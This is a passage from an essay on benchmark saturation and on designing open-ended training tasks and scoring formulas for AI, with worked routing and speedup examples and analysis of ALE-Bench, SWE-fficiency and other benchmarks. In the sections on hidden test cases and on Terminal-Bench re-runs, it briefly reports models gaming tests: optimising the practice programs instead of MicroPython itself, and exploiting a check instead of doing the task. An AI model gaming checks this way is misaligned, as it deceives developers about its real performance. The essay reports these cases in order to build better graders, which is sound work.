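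FrontierMath shows how quickly even very hard problems can stop being useful. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which typically take a specialist several hours and, for the hardest, days. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. All but twelve of the 338 problems are private, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of them.

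The best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, but had forecast a score of only 32% for the end of 2026, rising to 97% in 2030. On 12 September, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that AI had not yet solved in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

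Some of the rise may be due to corrections. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. But the errors cannot explain most of the rise, because even if no model could have scored on the flawed third, a score of 40% on the whole benchmark would have been 60% on the sound problems, still far below 94%.

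### Whether restocking can continue

New tasks cost very little when a program can set and check the problems. DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build, while a generator can produce 100,000 problems for the cost of running a short program. Inventing new kinds of problem is the hard part. A higher level in the sorting generator gives the model longer lists to sort, but doesn't teach it to plan an experiment or design a database. Zeng and colleagues also point out that difficulty is hard to control in work that a program cannot grade, such as creative writing or in-depth research.

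Other tasks need people who can write something difficult for the model and then tell whether it has succeeded. This becomes harder as models catch up with the experts. Specialists wrote the FrontierMath problems, which still contained many errors. Companies that sell training tasks also struggle with quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher worried about contractors using language models to do their work.

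First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, shows how much work it can take to keep supplying new problems. Each batch has ten new problems. For the third batch, in October 2026, thirty expert reviewers met for two days to grade solutions from five AI systems. The best system solved nine problems, up from seven in the previous batch, and between them the five systems solved all ten. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for a total of $36, which is far less than it costs to have experts grade the solutions.

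Hard software tasks are also in short supply. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and often had to guess how long the long ones would take a person. By March 2026, its task set was nearly saturated. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

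Barber and Denain's prices come from a single period, so they can't show whether expert-written tasks are getting more expensive. AI may also bring some costs down, as it did by helping to find the errors in FrontierMath. But as a model improves, fewer people can write a task that it fails and prove that the task itself is sound. Generators avoid this problem only in fields where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

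Benchmark makers can also use problems that nobody has solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. These problems would be almost as useless for pass/fail training as problems that models nearly always solve.

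## Designing tasks that experts could never finish

An Erdős problem gives a model nothing to learn from until the model can solve it, because a proof that almost works gets the same grade as no proof. Planning routes for a fleet of delivery vans is also very hard, but almost anyone can draw up a plan that gets every parcel delivered. A specialist can find shorter routes, and could probably shorten them again with another week's work. This makes route planning a deep task, one where skilled people can make progress but cannot reach the best possible result.

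### Three meanings of "never solved"

When people say that experts could never fully solve a task, they may mean any of three things:

- Nobody has solved it yet, as with an open conjecture in mathematics.
- Experts improve their result for as long as they work, but never reach the best possible one.
- Nobody knows the best possible result, or nobody can prove that a given result is the best.

A task is deep only if solutions to it can keep improving. A conjecture can stay open for a century without anyone producing a partial result to grade. On a small routing problem, every decent program may find the same plan, even though nobody has proved it is the shortest. All the attempts then get the same score, and the model learns nothing from them.

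A task can also be deep when everyone knows what a perfect result would be. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 long engineering tasks for AI agents, including one to train a small language model to solve chess puzzles. A perfect result would be to solve every puzzle, but an agent can get steadily closer to that without reaching it. Not knowing the best possible result mainly affects scoring, because the grader cannot express a result as a percentage of the best.

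### Why an unsolved problem is not enough

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a collection of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. It began with 14 problems, and Epoch AI expanded it to 50 in July 2026. Each problem comes with a program that can check a proposed solution, though no solution was known when the problem was added. One problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular kind of symmetry. A computer can quickly check whether a polynomial qualifies, but no known technique, including a very large search, could find one. Mathematicians working with AI had found one by August.

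The checking program only accepts or rejects, so a model's pass rate on such a problem is 0% until it can solve the whole thing, and may then rise suddenly. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the problems. Three of the other models Epoch AI tested on it could also solve it at least some of the time.

A model could learn from a problem that it solves only some of the time, but not for long, because the solution is published where later models can look it up, and Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it. The collection serves its purpose of showing whether AI can make new discoveries, but it doesn't provide a score for comparing models.

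Some of the problems may also be impossible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% of them are, and probably less than 40%. In September, Epoch AI removed a problem because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check. In training, an impossible problem would use up computing time and never produce a pass.

Developers also can't count on a problem lasting as a training task just because nobody has solved it yet. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months in 2026. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

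A pass mark also hides partial progress. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. If only full solutions passed, those roughly 100 partial solutions would get the same grade as the thousands of problems on which the model made no progress.

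Several of Epoch AI's open problems are to beat an existing record, and Epoch AI marks them as solved once anyone does. It reasons that mathematicians will have put less effort into the new record, so beating that one would be harder to interpret. For training, a grader that reported the value each attempt reached would work better. An attempt that fell just short of the record would then score higher than one that fell far short, and a model could keep improving after breaking the record.

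### What a deep task needs

A deep task should come with a weak but working starting solution, so that a model's first attempts don't all score zero. *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 20 machine-learning tasks and 10 classic combinatorial problems, such as finding a short route through a set of points. For the machine-learning tasks, an AI agent wrote the starting programs and four experts revised them, leaving plenty of room for improvement. With a starting program, even a model that is still bad at the task can get different grades for its attempts, depending on whether each one breaks the program, leaves it unchanged or improves it.

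Giving a model a valid starting solution does not always prevent invalid answers. On the combinatorial problems, where models had to write out each answer directly instead of writing a program to find it, smaller open models started from a valid answer but still gave invalid ones about 80% of the time.

A task should also have many independent ways to improve the result. If everything depends on one trick, the attempts that find it get one grade and the rest get another, much as on a pass/fail task. If a model finds the trick 95% of the time, all eight attempts get the same grade in about 66% of groups of eight. If the task instead has ten equally valuable improvements, and the model finds each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight attempts get the same grade in only 1.7% of groups.

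A developer can look for this kind of depth by giving a model more time. Cole and colleagues use a scale on which the starting solution scores 0 and an estimate of the best attainable result scores 100. On five of their tasks, doubling the time limit raised the scores of two strong models by 10 points, but both still finished 50 points below the estimate. The gains slow as a run goes on. On two of those tasks, scores rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a run and by 2 in the last.

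Measuring quality must take far less effort than producing it, because the grader has to judge every attempt. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run involved about 5.3 million attempts. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need almost 900,000 hours. Training on long tasks uses fewer attempts, but expert marking would still be too slow for most such tasks.

The final grade should come from hidden test cases, or the model may learn to do well only on the cases it can see. In *OWE-Bench*, agents scored an average of 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases they had worked with. One in seven attempts at software tasks passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden ones. In a task to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python programming language, GPT-6.1 Sol made the practice programs faster instead of the language itself. A grader that used only the practice programs would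 have rewarded this.

The model also needs feedback while it works, because otherwise it has no way to measure whether its last change made the program better or worse. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks from ByteDance's Seed research group, provides feedback in two ways. Agents can run their own tests as often as they like, and they can submit work to a separate grader that runs hidden cases and returns a score or a diagnosis. Human experts would need an average of 57 hours per task, so there is a lot of time to use the feedback.

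Task designers have to limit feedback from hidden cases, because an agent that can ask for a score thousands of times can adjust its work to fit those cases. *EdgeBench* makes agents wait between submissions. *OWE-Bench* gives them no feedback from the hidden cases. In its aircraft-design task, agents can measure parts and make a few practice flights, but they cannot run the simulator that produces the grade.

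Feedback is only possible if the grader can score unfinished work, which is easier when the score measures a quantity. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses four open-ended benchmarks, ranging from programming contests to code for AI chips, and all four have automatic graders that can score intermediate solutions.

### Building a delivery-routing task

Suppose a developer wants a model to write a program that plans parcel deliveries. The program reads a list of 200 addresses and the driving distances between them, divides the addresses among ten vans that can each carry 25 parcels, and orders each van's stops. The model has eight hours to write the program, and the program has one minute to plan the deliveries for each list. The program cannot try every plan, because even a single van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 quintillion orders.

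The model's starting solution is a short program that always sends a van to the nearest remaining address until the van is full, then sends it back to the depot. This delivers every parcel, but the vans drive farther than necessary. For example, a van might have three stops on a straight road, at 1 km and 4 km east of the depot and 1.5 km west of it. The program sends the van to the stop 1 km east first. It chooses the western stop next because that is 2.5 km away, while the other eastern stop is 3 km away. The van then drives 5.5 km to the last stop and 4 km home, for a total of 13 km. Visiting both eastern stops first would take 11 km.

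The model can improve this program in many ways. It can reverse part of a route, move an address from one van to another, or swap two addresses between vans. It can make the program calculate distances faster, so that the program can try more changes in a minute. It can also let the program temporarily accept a slightly longer plan if this may lead to a much shorter one later.

The grader's validity check confirms that each address gets exactly one visit, that no van carries more than 25 parcels, and that every route starts and ends at the depot. When a practice plan fails, the model gets a specific message, such as "address 48 visited twice". Li and colleagues use similar messages in *OPT-BENCH*. The check should also cover anything important that the total distance doesn't measure. Without a limit on working hours, for example, a program could shorten the total distance by giving one driver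 a fourteen-hour day.

An invalid plan should get the lowest grade for that list, but it need not reduce the score for the whole attempt to zero. If one invalid plan out of 50 did that, a group of promising but unreliable programs could all get zero, and the model would learn nothing from their differences.

**The measured quantity.** The grader adds up the distances itself and reports the total. Unlike the running times that Chambon and colleagues measured, this total is the same every time the grader checks a given plan. The plan can still depend on the machine, because a faster computer lets the program try more changes in its minute. All the programs should therefore run on identical machines with nothing else running.

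An instance is one list of addresses. The model gets 20 lists for practice, and the grader uses 50 hidden ones, including some from towns with a different layout. If the grader used the practice lists, the model could spend its eight hours finding good routes for them and write a program that just prints those routes. All the attempts in a group should be graded on the same hidden lists, so that no program scores higher because it got easier towns. New lists are easy to make, because nobody needs to know the shortest plan for a list to use it.

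**The reference solution.** The developer runs the best available routing software on each hidden list for ten hours, instead of one minute. Suppose the plans from the starting solution average 1,000 km and the reference plans average 820 km. The grader uses these two averages to set its scale, but a program that averages 815 km still gets a higher grade than one that matches the reference. *OPT-BENCH* similarly takes its reference for the combinatorial problems from methods that experts use to find good solutions, not from the best possible solutions.

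The developer should then check that the task is difficult for the right reason. If the model can install the same routing software, it may learn little beyond how to install it. *OWE-Bench* tested the closest public tools on its tasks wherever possible, and none scored above 0.259 out of a maximum of 1. If a public tool does well on the routing task, the developer can leave it out of the environment or add a delivery rule that it doesn't support.

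Test runs with current models show how much room for improvement a task leaves. Cole and colleagues rejected a task if a leading model's average over three attempts was at least two-thirds of the way from the starting solution to the ceiling. They also reviewed the quality of the grading and resistance to cheating. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, but only 26 made it into the benchmark. This suggests that good deep tasks are hard to make, even though one routing task can produce any number of lists.

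### Restating a pass/fail task around a quantity

Some pass/fail tasks already measure a quantity that could serve as an open-ended score. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined the tests for all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents use a computer's command line. In 18, the test measures a quantity, compares it with a threshold and discards the number. In one of these, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but reports only whether it was fast enough.

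The developer can make a task like this open-ended by recording the number and using the rest of the test as a validity check. Dong and colleagues changed the tests for 13 of the tasks to print the number, then ran four models on them. On one task, three of the models passed on every attempt, but one of them typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two made it only 1.3 times as fast.

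Most tasks need more rewriting than this. Dong and colleagues found no discarded quantities in a sample of 80 tasks from three other benchmarks, although the sample was too small to show that there are none. The developer has to decide what would make one correct result better than another, then reward that while still requiring correctness:

| Pass/fail task | Open-ended version | Validity check |
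|---|---|---|
| List the hundred biggest customers in under a second | List them as fast as possible | The list is correct |
| Design a building that meets the safety rules | Design the cheapest such building | The building meets the safety rules |
| Find a mathematical object larger than the record | Find the largest one possible | The object has the required properties |

*OWE-Bench* has a task like the one in the middle row. Agents improve a method for sizing the parts of a concrete building, and a design is graded on cost only after it passes the structural checks.

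Dong and colleagues describe this change as replacing an answer with a preference, such as "faster is better". Someone has to write a new answer for every pass/fail task, while one preference can serve a whole field. The routing grader, for example, works for any town.

Replacing a pass/fail task with one that has an open-ended score may change the skill it teaches. A developer could replace "fix this bug" with "make this program faster without breaking it", but the model would then practise speeding up programs instead of finding bugs. Scoring each fix by how few lines it changes would keep the original task, but the shortest fix is often not the best one. If the purpose is to teach the model to find bugs, the pass/fail version may be better.

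Questions with one right answer are especially hard to restate as tasks with open-ended scores. Once a model has correctly added up a company's invoices, it cannot improve the total. Proofs of general statements are also difficult, because there is often nothing to measure until the proof is complete. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems require such a proof, not an object that a program can check. Their benchmark instead uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, which makes the grading reliable, but a proof still either passes or fails.

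The results of other tasks vary widely in quality, but there is no natural unit for measuring it. *ArenaRL* (2026) deals with tasks such as planning a trip, where a good plan has to be sensible, practical and suited to the traveller. There is rarely a single best plan, and language models used as graders are often poor at telling good plans apart.

One solution is to grade work against a list of separate requirements. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write small web applications. A language model first checks whether the code is valid and would run, then checks the application against a list of requirements, such as whether a panel opens when the user clicks a button. Among applications that run, those that violate fewer requirements get higher grades, and serious violations lower the grade more than minor ones.

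This gives different grades to applications that a pass mark would treat alike, but the grade stops rising once an application meets every requirement, so an adequate application and an excellent one can both get full marks. A longer list would make full marks harder to reach, but someone has to think of the extra requirements.

### Every task has a ceiling

No task has unlimited room for improvement, but training only requires the limit to be well above what the current model can reach. There are only so many ways to assign 200 addresses to ten vans, so at least one delivery plan must be the shortest. Other tasks have physical limits, such as the maximum speed of a chip.

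Developers can often estimate how much room for improvement is left. Suppose a mathematical argument shows that no set of plans for the hidden lists can average less than 790 km. The reference solution averages 820 km, so nobody can improve on it by more than 30 km, or about 4%. A model whose programs average 900 km can improve by at least 80 km, because the reference solution is that much shorter.

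Such estimates are often uncertain. Of the 26 ceilings in *OWE-Bench*, only six are exact answers. Another six are engineering estimates, such as how fast a chip could run the code, and four are the best known result plus a margin. Eight come from a model or a reference solution, and the other two are targets the authors set. Cole and colleagues warn that some ceilings may be out of reach and that agents may exceed others. If the grade stops rising at a ceiling that was estimated too low, the task will saturate while there is still room to improve.

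A task can also saturate well below its true ceiling. If the model always writes the same well-known kind of program, its eight attempts might all average between 831 and 832 km. Their grades would then differ mostly because of luck in the programs' searches. A developer should therefore check whether the differences between attempts reflect better ideas, as well as how far the best attempt is from the ceiling.

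Even the last small gains may be useful. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that optimization problems will always be relevant in some sense, because even if AI does all the work, people will still want it to use resources well. For example, a delivery company with thousands of vans would pay for a plan that shortened its routes by 1%.

But a shorter plan can be valuable to the company without teaching the model much. To get from 1,000 to 850 km, the model probably has to test ideas, find what slows its program down and drop changes that don't help, and it can use these skills on other tasks. To get from 821 to 820 km, it may only have to tune one number to suit this kind of town. Once most of the remaining improvement would come from such tuning, the developer should replace the task or make it harder, even if nobody has found the shortest plan.

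## Scoring quality without a pass mark

The routing grader measures kilometres and the purchases grader measures seconds, so a developer has to convert both to a common scale before averaging them. Training methods that only rank attempts at the same task can skip this step. Anyone who compares models across many tasks needs it, and the choice of conversion formula can change which model comes first.

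### One example, four scores

Suppose a task comes with a program that takes 100 seconds to run, and an expert has written a version that takes 25. Three models submit correct versions that take 50, 24 and 12.5 seconds. With a pass mark at the expert's time, the first model gets 0 and the other two get 1. GSO, a benchmark in which models try to speed up real software, uses a similar pass mark. According to Epoch AI, a model passes if it achieves at least 95% of a human programmer's speedup.

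A linear score measures how far a model has got from the starting solution towards the reference solution:

linear score = (starting time − new time) / (starting time − expert's time)

The starting program scores 0 and the expert's program scores 1. The three models score 0.67, 1.01 and 1.17. No program can score more than 1.33, the score for taking no time.

The linear scores change if the grader measures speed instead of time. The three programs are 2, 4.2 and 8 times as fast as the starting program, and the expert's is 4 times as fast, so the scores become 0.33, 1.06 and 2.33. The gap between the second and third scores is now about eight times as large, although the programs are the same.

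A log-ratio score counts multiples instead of amounts:

log-ratio score = log(starting time / new time) / log(starting time / expert's time)

The first model made the program twice as fast and the expert made it four times as fast, so the first model scores log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. The other two models score 1.03 and 1.5. These scores are the same whether the grader measures time or speed.

A capped score stops rising once a model matches the reference. If the log-ratio score is capped at 1, the three models get 0.5, 1 and 1. The first now gets partial credit, but the third scores no higher than the second, even though its program is almost twice as fast.

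A percentile score is the share of earlier results that a new result beats. Suppose the grader has a pool of ten earlier programs, which take 90, 80, 70, 60, 45, 40, 30, 26, 22 and 15 seconds. The three models' programs beat 40%, 80% and 100% of them. If ten more programs with times between 13 and 23 seconds joined the pool, the second model's score would fall from 80% to 40%, even though its program had not changed. Once a program beats the whole pool, making it faster does not raise its score.

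| Score | 50 seconds | 24 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the expert's time | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-ratio, capped at 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear, in time | 0.67 | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| Linear, in speed | 0.33 | 1.06 | 2.33 |
| Log-ratio | 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| Percentile in the pool of ten | 40% | 80% | 100% |

The formulas give different scores here because the times differ by large factors. Their scores would be close on the routing task, where the starting solution averages 1,000 km and the reference 820 km. A program that averages 900 km would get a linear score of 0.56 and a log-ratio score of 0.53, and one that averages 815 km would get 1.03 on both.

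### Why use a logarithm

Dong and colleagues derive the log-ratio score from two requirements. The first is that the score should not depend on the unit of measurement, so a program should get the same score whether its time is recorded as 50 seconds or 50,000 milliseconds. For a positive quantity such as time, this means the score can depend only on the ratio of the starting time to the new time, because the units cancel. We write this ratio as x and the score as f(x).

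The second requirement is that credit should add up. If one change makes a program twice as fast and another makes the result four times as fast again, the final program is eight times as fast as the original. Its score should be the sum of the scores for the two changes, so f(8) = f(2) + f(4). In general:

f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm, f(x) = k log x. Setting k to 1 divided by the logarithm of the expert's speedup gives the expert a score of 1. In the example, the expert's fourfold speedup is two doublings, so each doubling is worth 0.5. The 12.5-second program is eight times as fast as the original, which is three doublings, so it scores 1.5.

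Other reasonable scores don't have this property. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 coding agents on 32 tasks that involve speeding up scientific programs. Each correct program was scored by the share of the original running time it saved. The first doubling in speed is worth 0.5 on this scale, the second adds 0.25 and the third 0.125.

In their results, the ranking depends on the formula. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved 67.4% of the running time on average and Claude Opus 5.5 saved 59.4%. But Opus had the higher geometric mean speedup, 3.94 against 3.83, even though its provider's safety system stopped three of its runs, which counted as failures. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the speedups and converts the result back, so very large speedups raise it more than they raise the average share of time saved.

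Whether equal multiples should earn equal credit depends on the score's purpose. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, recommends the geometric mean when relative improvements matter equally, and other averages when absolute improvements do. In the example, the first doubling of speed saves 50 seconds and the third saves 12.5, so a company that pays for computing by the second might prefer the linear score. The log-ratio score also doesn't measure difficulty, and the third doubling may take far more skill than the first.

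Logarithms do solve one problem with averages. Suppose program A is twice as fast as program B on one task and half as fast on another. A's speed relative to B averages (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25, but B's speed relative to A also averages 1.25, so each seems to be 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging logarithms, is 1 in both directions. For this reason, *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) uses it to compare the speed of bug fixes.

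### Why clip the score at three

Log-ratio scores can become very large when the reference solution is barely better than the starting solution. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) contains 498 tasks in which a model has to speed up code from a widely used Python library, with an expert's improvement as the reference. In one task, the expert made the code only 1.001 times as fast, so a model that doubled the speed would get a log-ratio score of 693. Dong and colleagues calculate that this task alone would account for a third of the total score.

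They therefore limit the score to between 0 and 3, and give 0 to any result that fails the validity check. With n tasks, each task can then add at most 3/n to the average. In the example, a score of 3 means the program runs in about 1.6 seconds, 64 times as fast as the original. They call the limit of 3 a convention and don't derive it.

If all of a model's attempts reached the clip, they would get the same score, as they do when they all reach a pass mark. Dong and colleagues treat frequent clipping as a sign that the reference is too weak and should be replaced. They also recommend leaving out tasks whose reference barely beats the starting solution.

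There are other ways to limit extreme scores. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests agents on tuning the settings of machine-learning programs, limits linear scores to between −1 and 1, so a result better than the reference gets no extra credit. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) scores some of its tasks on a curve that gives 0.6 at the reference and approaches 1 smoothly beyond it. Better results always score higher on this curve, but far beyond the reference the differences may be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

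The log-ratio score works only for positive quantities. An investment strategy, for example, can lose money, and a negative return has no logarithm. *OR-License* (2026) scores agents' solutions to planning problems as a ratio to an expert's. It first converts quantities that can be negative into positive numbers in a way that preserves their order, but the size of the gaps between solutions then depends on the conversion. Dong and colleagues instead use the linear score, with the same limits of 0 and 3, for quantities without a natural zero.

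Accuracy has a known maximum, so a score can instead use the logarithm of a result's distance from that maximum. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) reports that the benchmark AIRS-Bench does this. A rise from 90% to 99% accuracy then counts as much as a rise from 99% to 99.9%, because each removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. A perfect result would get an infinite score, so this formula also needs a limit.

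### What a pass mark hides on ALE-Bench

Dong and colleagues analysed published runs from eight benchmarks to test whether an open-ended score separates models that tie under a pass mark. They could compare different scores for the same runs on five of the benchmarks. They didn't train any models, so their results are evidence about ranking models, not training them.

The clearest case is *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), which uses 40 problems from contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese company. The contests last from about four hours to two weeks and typically attract around 1,000 people. In one problem, a delivery worker has to choose 50 of 1,000 food orders and find the shortest route for picking up and delivering them. Nobody can compute the best possible answers to these problems, so contestants keep improving their programs until time runs out.

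ALE-Bench's official score depends on where a model would have ranked among the human contestants. Dong and colleagues compared that score with a pass mark set at the median contestant's result and with the clipped log-ratio score. For the log-ratio, they used a bottom-quartile contestant as the starting point and the median contestant as the reference.

They then sorted the top ten models under each score into tiers. A model joins the leader's tier unless it is significantly worse than the leader, in which case it starts a new tier. The official score and the log-ratio score each gave three tiers. The pass mark gave only one, because five models beat the median contestant on 39 of the 40 problems.

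Almost all the information lost by using a pass mark was about performance above it. A capped score, which gives partial credit up to the median contestant and no extra credit beyond that, still put all ten models in one tier. When Dong and colleagues kept the pass mark but added credit for the margin above it, they got all three tiers back. The exact number of tiers is uncertain because there were only 40 problems. When they repeatedly resampled the problems, the pass mark gave one tier every time, while the log-ratio score gave at least two in 99.6% of cases.

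The official score also has a ceiling, because no model can rank higher than first. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports results on an ALE-Bench problem where a program draws a polygon around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. One group of agents averaged 571,927 points, more than the winning human, and an entry by GPT-6 Astra scored 589,508. A ranking against the human contestants would put both in first place. Imajuku and colleagues expected models to overtake the best humans eventually, and noted that raw scores can still separate those models.

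### Why a higher pass mark doesn't fix this

Once most models beat the median contestant, the obvious remedy is to raise the pass mark. Dong and colleagues could test this without new tasks, because they could compare each ALE-Bench result with any mark they chose. They divided the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, then counted the tiers among the top ten in each set:

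| Score | Tiers, earlier models | Earlier models with zero on every task | Tiers, later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median contestant | 1 | 9% | 1 |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 89% | 2 |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 0% | 1 |
| Six pass marks per task | 2 | 0% | 3 |
| Capped at the reference | 2 | 0% | 1 |
| Linear | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Percentile among earlier models | 2 | 0% | 2 |
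| Log-ratio, no upper limit | 1 | 0% | 3 |
| Log-ratio, clipped at three | 2 | 0% | 3 |

A pass mark at the contest winner's result separated some of the later models. But 89% of the earlier models never reached it on any problem, so it could not rank them. With the mark that best separated the earlier models, the top ten later models all fell into a single tier. Each mark separated models only within a narrow range of ability, and a higher mark moved that range up without widening it. In the example with three programs, moving the pass mark from 25 to 12.5 seconds would separate the second program from the third, but would give the first and second the same grade.

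Setting a different pass mark for each problem didn't help either. Dong and colleagues set each mark so that half of the earlier models passed, but the top ten later models still formed one tier. Using six marks on every problem worked, but a six-step grade is already close to a continuous score.

The linear score did poorly because a few problems dominated it. On one problem, the contest scores ranged over four orders of magnitude. The top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of the total linear score, but only 11% of the total log-ratio score. Percentiles did fairly well in both periods, but adding models to the comparison pool or removing them reversed the order of up to a third of the pairs.

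Clipping mattered less than taking the logarithm. It affected only 4% of runs, and the later models formed three tiers with or without it. The clipped score also agreed closely with the ratings AtCoder's system would give the models, about as closely as the median pass mark did.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that models pass or fail, provides similar evidence. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the top ten systems all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51, so their results differed on only the other 164. They estimate that the benchmark provides 2.3 times as much information about a system of median ability as about one in the top ten.

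The ALE-Bench comparison has limits. Dong and colleagues had to estimate many of the release dates, although they got the same number of tiers from the 32 later models whose dates they could verify. They also changed only the pass mark, while a new version of a benchmark usually has new tasks. A narrow range is also less of a problem in training than in a ranking, because a training task only has to separate attempts by one model. A pass mark could therefore remain useful in training if it were raised as that model improved.

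### Differences among programs that pass

Dong and colleagues re-ran Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, giving each model three attempts per task. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro had statistically indistinguishable pass rates, even though Opus had a large lead in speed on one task. The three differed even more on another task, which was to recover a machine-learning model with as little error as possible. Their typical errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, so the largest was almost 40 times the smallest.

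Of the attempts that passed, 69% beat the reference solution. Two of GPT-5.3-Codex's passing attempts exploited the test instead of doing the task, and both stood out in the measurements.

These differences did not produce a much better ranking of the models. A test that used the measured quantities separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass/fail separated three. The additional pair was Opus and Gemini, and Dong and colleagues could no longer distinguish the two when they looked only at passing attempts. Three attempts per task are probably too few for a firm ranking.

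The re-run is the part of their study most relevant to training, because it compares results on the same task. But it measured differences between models, whereas a training update depends on differences between attempts by the same model, which could be much smaller.

### Where an open-ended score gained nothing

On the other four benchmarks, the open-ended score gained little or nothing. Here are the number of tiers among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency:

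| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Official score | Pass mark | Capped score | Open-ended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | same as pass mark | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | same as pass mark | 3 | 3 | not available |

SWE-fficiency's official score was already open-ended, but it distinguished models less well than a pass mark did. Ma and colleagues divide a model's speedup by the expert's, so a model that makes a program 1.2 times as fast when the expert made it 5 times as fast gets 0.24. They rejected a simple pass rate because they expected it to be near 0% at first and near 100% later, which would leave little room to compare models. But in Dong and colleagues' analysis, a pass mark set at the expert's speedup separated the seven models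 into four tiers, while the official score put them all in one.

The problem was how the official score combines tasks. Ma and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. Suppose a model's code is twice as fast as the expert's on nine tasks, but the model breaks the program on a tenth task, which the expert made ten times faster. A broken program counts as no speedup, so the model scores 0.1 on that task, a tenth of the expert's speedup, and its harmonic mean is 0.69. Doubling its speed on the nine good tasks would raise the mean only to 0.82, while matching the expert on the tenth would raise it to 1.82.

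This also explains how Claude 4.5 Opus, the best model in Ma and colleagues' paper, could score only 0.225 even though more than a third of the runs that Dong and colleagues analysed beat the expert. The score mainly reflects how often a model fails. Partial credit below the expert's level was more useful on these tasks, and the capped score gave the most tiers.

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* from 75 old competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build machine-learning models. They counted how often an agent would have won a medal. They also published the raw scores, but found these hard to combine because each competition uses its own metric. Dong and colleagues used the gold medal as the reference for their open-ended score, which gave three tiers, while the medal count gave four.

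Many of these competitions have little or no room above the reference. *MLZero* (2025) lists the medal thresholds for several of them. In a competition to recognise cacti in aerial photographs, the median entry scored 0.9991 and a gold medal required 1.0000, the highest possible score. In a competition to identify dog breeds, where lower scores are better, the gold threshold was 0.0005, and even a perfect entry would get a linear score of only 1.001. Dong and colleagues also say that a few extreme results blur the differences between models.

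A percentile may suit such competitions better. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes an agent for machine-learning research, uses the agent's percentile on the human leaderboard as its main measure. An agent that rises from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard task has improved greatly but would still not earn a medal.

For METR's tasks, Dong and colleagues could not calculate an open-ended score because the published results stop at the human level. Only 3.7% of runs beat the human reference, so an open-ended score would probably have added little. The capped score gave three tiers, the same as the pass mark.

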